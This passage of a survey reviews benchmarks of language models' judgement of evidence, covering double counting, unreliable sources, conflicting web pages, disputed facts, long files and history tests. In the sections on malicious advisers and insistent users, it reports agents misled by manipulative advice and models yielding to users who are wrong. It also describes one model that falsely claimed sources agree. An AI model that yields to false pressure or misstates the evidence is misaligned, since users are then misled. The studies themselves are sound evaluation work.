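The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, accepting none of the claims when it should have accepted about 64%, as it did with one report. Forcing the model to answer true or false exaggerates this error, because when it could also answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the claims based on one report and none with the note. Different wording was enough to persuade Gemini completely, which is worrying because a propagandist can easily have a story rewritten.

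These models date from 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer ones on 500 invented scenarios and varied repetition and origin separately. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 2 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed it by 6. Giving that speaker an observation of their own changed it by 59 points, compared with 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. These results are much closer to what a historian would want. But in another part of the test, which also varied the quality of the evidence and the sources' track records, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choice by less than 1 point, so a model that accounts for copying in one arrangement of the evidence can evidently neglect it in another.

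An obvious remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can do harm. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which two sources each send three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt gives the correlation between errors from the same source, so the correct probability can be calculated exactly. Three exact copies from one source should count as one report. If the reports share only some errors (a correlation of 0.3), three that agree should count as 1.7 independent reports. Starting from even odds, they should raise the probability to 0.74, compared with 0.65 for one report and 0.86 for three independent reports.

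Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 cases where the errors were unrelated. Obeying it made their answers worse, increasing the average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. A rubric for historical disputes should therefore reward a model for working out how much a related witness adds. Two soldiers who heard the same order from the same officer are partly independent, because each could have misheard it differently.

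### Recognising a bad source and ignoring it

The SMeL Test measures whether models can disregard documents that no careful researcher would use. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, each with a web address, in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. They instructed the models to discard unreliable sources and, in the first task, to answer "I don't know" if nothing reliable remained. The table gives the percentage of failures when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

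| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction contains an answer | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| The fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| The model summarises both documents | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

o3 almost always chose the encyclopaedia over the story when it could compare them, but nearly always repeated a number from the story as fact when it had no other source. Langlois and Seignobos found the same error in readers who accept Herodotus because nobody contradicts him. o3 found summaries harder than direct contradictions, perhaps because the story supplied extra details that the encyclopaedia didn't rule out. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted in its reasoning that a document was fiction but still used a detail from it in the summary.

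Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with an invented contradiction inserted into each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the invented documents to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9% to 24%. However, most of Gemini's errors were "I don't know" answers, which it gave 22% of the time and which counted as errors. It often added that Reuters was the more trustworthy source.

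The scoring limits how well the test measures historical judgement. In the first task, a model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score. The test also rewards discarding a document because of where it appeared, which is reasonable for fan fiction but would have been a mistake with the German announcement about Katyn. Historians keep an unreliable source and ask which of its statements the author had reason to distort.

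Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between recognising a better source and relying on it. They gave models two sources that contradicted each other, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four of eight, and then swapped these records. They asked which source had the better record and, separately, which of the two reports the evidence supported.

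| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record (%) | Change in its choice when the records are swapped (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

If the two reports differed only in their sources' records, a reader should always side with the source that has the better record. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always name that source but took no account of its record. Qwen3.5-27B behaved almost the same way until the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, which raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not respond to either change. These changes nearly give the model the analysis that a historical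 test is supposed to elicit.

Models can adopt an answer that they have already judged wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with twelve models, mostly on problems in logic, arithmetic and science. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. The researchers separately measured whether a model could find the answer, whether it could check a proposed one, and whether it used a wrong proposal. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposal when checking it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when the model had already found them plausible. If the same holds for documents, a forged letter would be most misleading when the model already found its claims plausible.

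### Malicious advisers and insistent users

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking actions. Six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent them either honest or malicious advice. Honest advice raised the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the agents gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and honest advice 0.54.

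A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points of the loss. Robinson and colleagues recovered 36 points with a more elaborate procedure. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third obtains the action the agent would take unaided. A short program uses the rating to update a trust score for the adviser, and follows the advice only if that score exceeds the agent's own success rate.

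Both remedies also made agents lose 16 or 17 points when the advice was honest, which the formula explains. With the study's settings, an adviser who starts with a trust score of 0.5 and receives a positive rating *v* has a score of 0.5 + *v*²/4 after the first round. An agent that solves 70% of tasks alone will therefore overrule its own choice only if *v* is above 0.89. Historians face the same trade-off when they decide how far to distrust a witness who has a stake in the matter. The study used only 24 tasks, so its averages are more reliable than its comparisons between models.

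The person asking the question can also apply pressure. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions they had answered consistently, sometimes when the model was right and sometimes when it was wrong. They separated the ability to tell these situations apart from a general readiness to give way:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

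*H* is how often the model gives way when the user is right, *F* is how often it does so when the user is wrong, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means the model gives way easily. Suppose one model gives way to 90% of users who are right and 70% of users who are wrong. Its *d′* is 0.76 and its *c* is −0.90. A second model, with rates of 60% and 10%, has a *d′* of 1.53 and a *c* of 0.51. The second model corrects fewer of its own errors but is much better at telling a correction from an attempt to mislead it.

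GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling true claims from false ones, with *d′* between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral 3 models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time, whether the claim was true or false. Forceful wording made little difference, but citing a textbook that the model could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling the claims apart. The false claims cited invented textbooks and the true ones cited real textbooks, so a model that recognised the real titles had an advantage.

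Telling models to change an answer only on checkable grounds mostly made them change answers less often, whether or not the user was right. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave way from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if the user was right. A test of historical judgement therefore needs both false and correct challenges. For example, a user might falsely say that an archive had confirmed the minister's order, or correctly point out that the model had counted the newspaper twice.

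### Puzzles with lying witnesses

Logic puzzles can include witnesses who lie and still have an undisputed solution. *TruthQuest* (2025), from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes a 2024 benchmark of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without worked examples, models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families mostly scored close to chance, and even the better models struggled to work out what follows if a statement is false.

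These liars are very different from interested witnesses. If the subordinate says "the minister is a knave", exactly one of the two is a knave, and once the solver knows which, every statement by either is informative. A real witness lies about some things and not others, so catching the subordinate in one lie does not show that the rest of the testimony is false. A model could solve every such puzzle and still be unable to judge how much weight to give a self-serving confession.

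Detective stories are closer to a dossier. *Piecing Together Clues* (2023) introduced *DetectBench*, which includes a courtroom scene where a young man says he saw a murderer's black-rimmed glasses and beard from 20 metres away at about eleven at night. Other details put the murder at around eight and make it doubtful he could have seen so much through his window. The solver has to check what the witness could have known, as the historians' manuals recommend. *TurnaboutLLM* (2025) takes its problems from detective video games, where the task is to find the testimony that a piece of evidence contradicts.

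Del and Fishel (2022), in *True Detective*, collected 191 mysteries of about 1,200 words each. GPT-4 solved 38% of them, against 47% for the average person and over 80% for the best solvers. Those results come from an early generation of models, and the test can't simply be repeated today, because the puzzles came from a public website and may be in newer models' training data. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) raises this risk of contamination and describes another benchmark, *WHODUNIT*, that uses published fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie, which models may also have seen in training.

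Mystery writers also plant clues so that only one culprit fits, whereas archives may not contain enough evidence to identify one. A solver who has learned that every odd detail matters and that the evidence is always sufficient would be badly prepared for the dispute over the Reichstag fire.

### From a stated motive to a memoir

In the experiments where models did well, the prompt usually stated facts that a historian would have to find out, such as the adviser's bonus, the source's track record or the common origin of the reports. Models did worse when they had to identify motives in a sales pitch, when an unreliable article looked like ordinary news, or when bad advice came with arguments. GPT-6 Sol's perfect response to a swapped track record shows that some current models can make full use of a stated fact about a source, but it doesn't show whether they would find that fact themselves.

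Memoirists seldom state what they stand to gain, and they may conceal it, as Tobias concealed the official backing for his inquiry into the Reichstag fire. A model given his preface and his memorandum would need to detect the mismatch, connect it with the detective whom the inquiry set out to defend, identify which claims in the book it affects, and still account for it when giving a probability. If the model had an independent 80% chance of completing each step, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

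Memoirs also involve several motives at once. In the credit card experiment, a bigger bonus always gave the adviser more reason to mislead. A retired detective may want to avoid disgrace, protect a colleague and sell a book, and these motives could conflict even within a single sentence. Practice with bonuses between nothing and $1,000 would not teach a model which motive mattered most to him.

Experimenters could test whether a model can infer a source's motive to mislead by writing one invented memoir and placing it in four dossiers. In the first, an editor's note says that the author faced prosecution when he wrote it. In the second, a letter from his lawyer mentions the case. In the third, only the dates and his former posts reveal the danger, and in the fourth he was never at risk. A model that discounts the memoir in the first dossier but not in the third can account for a motive when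 told about the prosecution, but cannot infer one from the dates and posts. If it discounts the memoir just as heavily in the fourth, it is distrusting memoirs in general.

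## Tests on real accounts that disagree and on long files

An experimenter who invents a memoir controls how plainly it contradicts the other documents and how many pages surround it. In a real archive, sources disagree because of lies, mistakes or different definitions, and the detail that shows a witness's testimony is false may be hundreds of pages away from it. Researchers have mostly tested these difficulties separately, using some benchmarks with real accounts that disagree and others with very long texts.

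### Sorting web pages by their answers

Websites disagree about whether people with a cold should avoid dairy products. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, built the ConfRAG benchmark from questions like this. They generated questions about subjects such as health, food and technology, added others from existing collections, and kept 1,814 that were likely to divide opinion. For each question, they searched Google and saved up to ten pages of about 2,000 words each. GPT-4o extracted each page's answer and reasons and grouped the pages that agreed. Two people checked each set of groups, and a third helped them settle disagreements. The groups contradicted one another for 57.2% of the questions.

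To get full marks, a model has to divide the pages into the right groups, state each group's answer and give the reasons behind it. On dairy, one group of pages might say that a milk protein increases mucus, and another that milk soothes a sore throat. A program scores each of the three parts from 0 to 1 by measuring how closely the model's groups match the reference groups and searching its answers and reasons for keywords.

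| | Groups | Answers | Reasons | Valid groupings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 31 |

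These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The task was also easier than a historian's, because Yuan and colleagues gave each model only five pages and specified how many groups to form.

The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they were. An invalid grouping, such as one that leaves out a page or puts a page in two groups, scores zero. If GPT-4.1's average of 0.47 includes those zeros, its valid groupings averaged about 0.61, which is much closer to the human score. The volunteers themselves scored 0.51 for answers, which suggests that the keyword search misses many acceptable answers.

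GPT-4.1's answer score fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four. Historical disputes often involve more than two explanations, as the Reichstag fire does. Yuan and colleagues also removed any page that seemed to support several conflicting answers. That rule would have excluded the detective Zirpins's report on the fire, which both camps have quoted.

### Remembering a second account

ConfRAG gives models the conflicting pages, but Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models can remember a conflict without any documents. To find facts that models have seldom seen, they built their closed-book benchmark, ElephantBench, from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They used Qwen3.6-27B to find pairs of pages that disagreed about the same fact, and GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the pairs into 8,254 candidate questions.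 An AI agent then searched for independent support for both answers, and people reviewed the results, leaving 1,094 questions. One asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, the date of her baptism.

Pan and colleagues told the models to give every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed. They tested 32 models, some of which appear here.

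| Model | Both accounts (%) | Only one (%) | Neither, or a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |

The best models almost always recalled at least one of the two accounts, but they left out the other nearly half the time. A benchmark with one right answer per question would not have shown this weakness. Different models left out different accounts, and on 81.2% of the questions at least one of the 32 models gave both.

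Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each account, to find out why models fail to recall some accounts. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in support for the rarer account went with a rise of 15 percentage points in how often models gave both accounts. The same increase for the more common account went with a fall of 4 points. These are only correlations, and the collection stands in for training data that most developers keep secret. But if the amount of text is the cause, a government that fills newspapers with its own version of an event could make models fail to recall the rival version.

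Reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but it slightly lowered the shares of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. None of the models, which the abstract does not name, reliably acknowledged the disputes, and reasoning did more harm than good.

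The instructions may explain part of the difference. A model that has to list every value it remembers can use its reasoning to search for a second one, while a model that only has to answer a question may use its reasoning to choose a single value. This sometimes happened even in ElephantBench. When asked when the abolitionist Frederick Douglass was born, Qwen3.5 2B answered 1818 without reasoning and added that some sources give 1817. With reasoning switched on, it claimed that biographies and official records consistently confirm 1818, and it lost half the credit.

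Douglass supposed that he was born in about 1817, but an inventory his owner kept gives 1818. A historian would probably prefer the inventory, because Douglass could only estimate his age and the owner had little reason to record a false one. Qwen3.5 2B also chose 1818, but it did not give this reasoning and wrongly suggested that the records all agree.

### Reporting a conflict and judging it

Most tests of disagreement reward a model only for reporting the rival accounts, not for judging how probable each one is.

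One published question in *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks where the 44th president of the United States was born, and the reference answers are Honolulu and Mombasa. A model that answers only "Honolulu" gets partial credit. It would get full credit for presenting the two cities as equally credible, and probably also for answering "Honolulu" and adding that a false conspiracy theory names Mombasa. Another question asks how the activist Rachel Corrie died in Gaza in 2003, and a model has to offer both "accidental" and "murdered" without weighing the evidence for either.

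Wikidata handles the same false claim about Barack Obama better. *What a Publication Tells You* (2022) found that the database includes the statement that he was born in Kenya, labelled as coming from a conspiracy theory. Editors can also mark the statement with the most scholarly support as preferred. *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure* (2025) describes how they record the scientific estimate of the Earth's age and note that Young Earth creationists dispute it. Readers can see both that people disagree and which side has the evidence.

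Some tests even penalise a model for judging between sources. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave models contradictory passages from Wikipedia, and its grading instructions treat an answer as only partly correct if it prefers one passage to the other. That makes sense when nothing in the passages favours either, but on a historical dossier it would reward a poor answer that lists both sides without weighing the evidence. Given the documents on Katyn available in 1944, a model could sort them into those that blamed Germany and those that blamed the Soviet Union, list each side's reasons, and earn full marks on ConfRAG's three measures without determining who shot the prisoners.

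The dairy question has the same problem. The pages that argue against avoiding milk include a study of volunteers whom researchers had infected with a cold virus, while one of the pages that argue for avoiding it is a general article about cold symptoms. A model gets no credit for identifying the study as better evidence.

Sometimes a careful reader can show that two accounts don't really conflict. Reports of the Columbine school shooting give 13 or 15 deaths, depending on whether they count the two gunmen. Leo Tolstoy was born on 28 August 1828 in the calendar Russia used then and on 9 September in the modern one. ElephantBench also has a question about a Kremlin critic who drank radioactive tea in London. It gives "heart failure" and "poisoning" as rival causes of death, although poison can make a heart fail. In such cases the best answer explains how both accounts can be true, and picking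 one would be premature.

Models were worse at recalling contradictions between reports, the kind of disagreement that matters most for historical disputes. On average, the 32 models gave both accounts for 18.0% of the questions where reports contradicted each other, compared with 38.9% where the sources had measured or estimated something differently. Differences in how famous the facts are may explain part of the gap.

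Testers could easily measure reporting and judging separately. A model would get a point for each account it mentions and would then assign each account a probability. Where the truth is known, a Brier score can grade those probabilities. A model that gave Honolulu and Mombasa 0.5 each would get both points for reporting but a much worse Brier score than one that gave Honolulu 0.999.

### Finding, linking and aggregating

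Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. Many models now accept a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. How well they use a text that long depends on what the question requires.

The easiest task is finding one sentence hidden in a long text. The leading models have largely mastered RULER, a standard benchmark with tasks of this sort, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). MRCR is harder because the text contains several similar passages and the model must find a particular one, such as the second poem on a topic. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a version with eight such passages, in texts of 8,000 to a million tokens.

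| Model | Average score up to 128,000 tokens | Average score up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 49.7 |

The averages in the last column include the shorter texts, which make up about 12% of the total. For texts between 128,000 and a million tokens, the averages must therefore have been about 42 for GPT-5.2 and 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a text was longer than a model could accept, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, so part of the decline may come from missing passages rather than from failures to recall text the model had received. The size of the decline also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its overall score when the longer texts were included, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%.

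NoLiMa tests the harder task of linking a question to a passage that shares no words with it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A search for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence they relied on. One version includes a statement that contradicts general knowledge, as if the text had put the opera house in another city. Historians need the same flexibility when a document uses an old name or an outdated border.

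The surrounding text also affects scores. In *UNREAL* (2026), a study of the model Nemotron-3-Nano, passages that a search had picked as relevant lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, even though the right passage was always present. A trial file is full of such passages, because dozens of witnesses describe the same street on the same night.

Huang and colleagues tested longer chains of links with GraphWalks, in which a model reads a list of connections between points and must, for example, name the points reached in a given number of steps. The models' scores varied more on longer texts, with a standard deviation of 14 points for texts up to 128,000 tokens and 23 points for texts up to a million. Two models that link facts equally well in a short dossier may therefore perform very differently on a long one.

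The hardest task is aggregating evidence, where the answer depends on most of the file. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built one set of questions from long lists of short texts, each with a date and a user's name. A model might have to work out whether positive reviews became more common after a certain date. Labelling one review is easy, but the model has to label hundreds, keep track of the dates and count correctly. Another set uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about how often players rolled dice or cast spells.

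Most models in the study scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though Bertsch and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. A count off by one scores 0.75, and a count off by five scores 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The models could label the items well enough but had trouble finding and combining them. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label every item before deciding which ones mattered, and 56.3% of the 2,400 responses the researchers analysed contained no answer. More reasoning did not reliably help other models either. For GPT-5 nano, a higher reasoning setting made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

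*Trained Agentic Context Management* reported in October 2026 that the leading models had still not mastered the lists in Oolong. It describes a version of Qwen3.6-35B that divides a long document among several agents. This system did worse than GPT-5.4 on short texts but matched it on texts of more than 40,000 tokens. On a RULER task that asks for the most common words, however, the system lost information when it combined its agents' results, and its score fell as the text grew longer.

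None of these tasks closely resembles studying a dossier. LongBench v2, which *ATLAS* also includes, comes closer, with 503 multiple-choice questions about realistic texts of 8,000 to two million words. Another component has 100 questions that require analysing several documents together. Scores on artificial tasks are a poor substitute for such tests. GPT-5.2 ranked third of the 26 models on artificial tasks that involved finding, linking and aggregating information in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but twelfth on practical tasks such as answering questions from documents and understanding code. Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the artificial tasks and sixth on the practical ones.

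### The witness on page 900

Suppose the file on the murdered critic is 900 pages long, or about 420,000 tokens. On page 900, a man named Brandt testifies that he heard the minister order the killing. He has no obvious reason to lie, but financial accounts on page 40 show that the newspaper that opposes the minister paid "the porter at 14 Mill Street", and a lease on page 510 shows that Brandt was that porter.

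A search for Brandt's name would find pages 510 and 900 but not page 40. A model that reads the file in order reaches the payment long before anything shows that the porter matters. If several agents share the file, the one with page 40 will probably leave the payment out of its summary, and the one with page 900 will then describe Brandt as a disinterested witness.

The payment greatly changes the value of Brandt's testimony. In the earlier calculation, an accusation multiplied the odds of the minister's guilt by 10 if the witness had nothing to gain and by 2 if the witness had a motive to accuse. Starting from even odds, Brandt's testimony raises the probability of guilt to 0.91 if nobody paid him, but only to 0.67 if the payment gave him as strong a motive as the subordinate's.

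Whether the payment gave him such a motive depends on the rest of the accounts. If the newspaper paid the same small fee to everyone it interviewed, including people who defended the minister, the entry is much less suspicious. If it paid only accusers, the model has to reassess the other accusers' testimony too. If there are four accusers, including Brandt, they would multiply the odds by 10,000 as independent witnesses with nothing to gain, but only by 16 as paid witnesses who each knew something separately. If the newspaper supplied all four with one story, the multiplier might be only 2. A model that finds page 40 but does not check the other payments cannot distinguish these cases.

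Testers could use four versions of the file to find out where a model fails:

| Version | Probability of guilt if the model accounts for the payment |
|---|---|
| Pages 40, 510 and 900 only | 0.67 |
| All 900 pages | 0.67 |
| All 900 pages, with Brandt's name on page 40 | 0.67 |
| All 900 pages, without the payment | 0.91 |

The differences between the figures matter more than their exact values. A model that discounts Brandt's testimony in the three-page version but not in the full file has trouble with long files. If adding his name to page 40 fixes this, the model could find the payment but had failed to connect it with him. A model that gives his testimony full weight even in the three-page version has either missed that connection or failed to account for how a payment can affect testimony.

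### Documents that lie on purpose

The tests of disagreement rarely cover intent to deceive the reader. Pan and colleagues sort their conflicts into changes over time, differences in definition, differences in measurement, and reports that simply contradict each other. A lie could only go in the last category, which would also include misprints. Their reviewers also removed harmful allegations, which is sensible for a public dataset but excludes much of what historians argue about.

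Other researchers use conflicts that can arise without anyone lying. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures whether models make overconfident claims when the evidence conflicts. Its questions include matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and questions with more than one possible meaning. Many tests rely on facts that change, such as who is president. A model can handle all these conflicts by identifying a date, a definition or an ambiguity, without assessing anyone's motives.

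Yuan and colleagues recognise that people write some web pages to promote a view, but they treat filtering out misleading material mainly as the search system's job and leave the model to reason faithfully about what remains. This would not work for history, because a filter that removed propaganda would have removed the German announcement about Katyn, which correctly named the killers.

In the tests of long texts, no one has a motive to mislead the reader. Nobody gains if a reader believes that Yuki lives near an opera house, and the transcript in which a model counts dice rolls is reliable. The experiments with invented sources vary the sources' motives and credibility, but mostly in short prompts that state the relevant facts openly.

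A small change to one ElephantBench question would make it test reasoning about motives. The question asks what cause of death Pakistani officials first announced for Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister assassinated in 2007. On the day of the attack the Interior Ministry reported a gunshot wound to the neck, but officials later announced that she had fractured her skull against her vehicle. None of the 32 models gave both accounts. A test of judgement would give models both statements, their dates and the medical evidence, then ask why the government changed its account, what it stood to gain, and how probable each cause of death is.

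For a longer test, researchers could take a document that later evidence exposed as a lie and place it in a large file of honest ones. Burdenko's report on Katyn would qualify, but to limit contamination, researchers would also need lies about events that few people have written about.

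## Benchmarks built on history

Several research teams have built benchmarks from historical material. The simplest ones measure whether a model knows facts about past societies. Others test whether it can find and read sources, write as a professional historian would, or resist a government's false account of an event. A Polish school exam comes closest to testing judgement, because it gives the model documents and includes questions about where they came from.

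### Facts from a databank

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024) introduced a test based on Seshat, a databank covering about 600 past societies, with more than 2,700 scholarly references. Each question is about whether a society had a particular feature, such as a legal code or a professional army, in a given period. The model chooses from "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent".

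Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* lists results for seven models on 36,577 of these questions. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 53.2% right, just ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 53.0%. Random guessing would give about 25%. Both models date from 2024. The study's first author, Jakob Hauser, said in an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, that he looked forward to testing newer models such as o3, which is now old too.

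The answer "inferred absent" often records an argument from silence by scholars. Deciding whether that argument is sound takes judgement, but the model isn't given the evidence and has to recall or guess what the scholars decided. A model that answers "absent" where they recorded "inferred absent" gets no credit, even though both answers mean that the society lacked the feature.

### Finding and reading sources

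HistBench has 414 questions based on the kinds of material historians work with, including manuscripts, inscriptions, maps and recordings. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, collected the questions from more than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors. The material covers 29 languages. Of the questions, 306 require an exact name, date or number, and the other 108 are multiple-choice. One question shows a land deed from early eighteenth-century New England and asks how a man named in it was connected with the Native American leader who conveyed the land. Another quotes a passage in Old Uyghur and asks which monk it mentions.

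Qiu and colleagues gave every model web search. They also built HistAgent, which equips GPT-4o with tools for transcribing handwriting, translating, and searching scholarly literature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

| System (2024 to 2025) | Basic | Intermediate | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18.1 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| o4-mini-high | 28.9 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
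| HistAgent | 28.9 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.9 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Grok 3 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

The extra tools raised GPT-4o's score by nine points. HistAgent reached 36.5% with two attempts at each question, so its score is not comparable with o3's 32.4%, which came from one attempt.

Oddly, o3 scored more than twice as high on the challenging questions, mostly written by professors, as on the basic ones. This is probably partly because Qiu and colleagues discarded any question that more than two strong models could answer without the source material, which would have removed many of the straightforward basic questions and left the obscure ones. The selection also partly explains the low scores, so 32% here isn't comparable to 32% on an ordinary exam.

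Newer models are probably much better at reading the material. RISE, a group at the University of Basel, runs a set of small tests on historical documents. On one that uses printed twentieth-century newspaper pages, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 96.8. Scores on this test can vary a good deal between runs (Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 82.5 in one and 64.4 in another), and a printed page is far easier to read than a damaged inscription. Still, the HistBench scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what models can read today.

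HistBench questions seldom require a model to judge whether a source is reliable, even if it can read every source. One question asks how many vehicles and men an ancient Chinese commander, Duo You, captured in an attack on the Xianyun people. The best-known account is an inscription on a bronze vessel that Duo You himself had made to commemorate the victory. A historian would wonder whether he exaggerated, but the question has one right answer, so a model would not score higher for doubting the number.

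When Qiu and colleagues checked the grading, they had the question writers assess a sample of 100 answers for whether the model could have been right by luck and whether its reasoning supported its conclusion. This is a useful check on a short answer, but it gives no credit for good reasoning that leads to a different answer.

### Writing like a professional historian

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) graded whole answers. Its benchmark, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions, the reference answers and 10,891 rubric criteria, an average of 27 per question.

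There are four tasks. In the first three, a model explains a term, sets out facts, or argues a historical point. In the fourth, it writes an essay as if it were a candidate in an imperial examination. A model judge, which Gao and colleagues chose for its agreement with historians, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = 100 × max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

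An answer loses 5 points for inventing a reference, for example, and 3 for failing to cite a classical text. An answer that earned 30 of 90 points but invented one reference would score 100 × 25/90, or about 28.

That would have been among the best results on the first three tasks. Of the 18 models, Qwen3-235B averaged 28.1, DeepSeek-R1 26.9, GPT-5.2 with reasoning 14.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.0 and Llama 4 Scout 2.7. Gao and colleagues give two averages for Gemini 3 Pro without extended reasoning, 26.7 and 29.3, so it came either fourth or first.

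The rubric divides these tasks into seven skills. The table shows the number of criteria for each skill and the share that three of the models met.

| Skill | Criteria | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining concepts | 1,002 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Organising facts | 6,452 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Comparing periods | 173 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning from evidence | 732 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
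| Overall evaluation | 315 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Integrating viewpoints | 97 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
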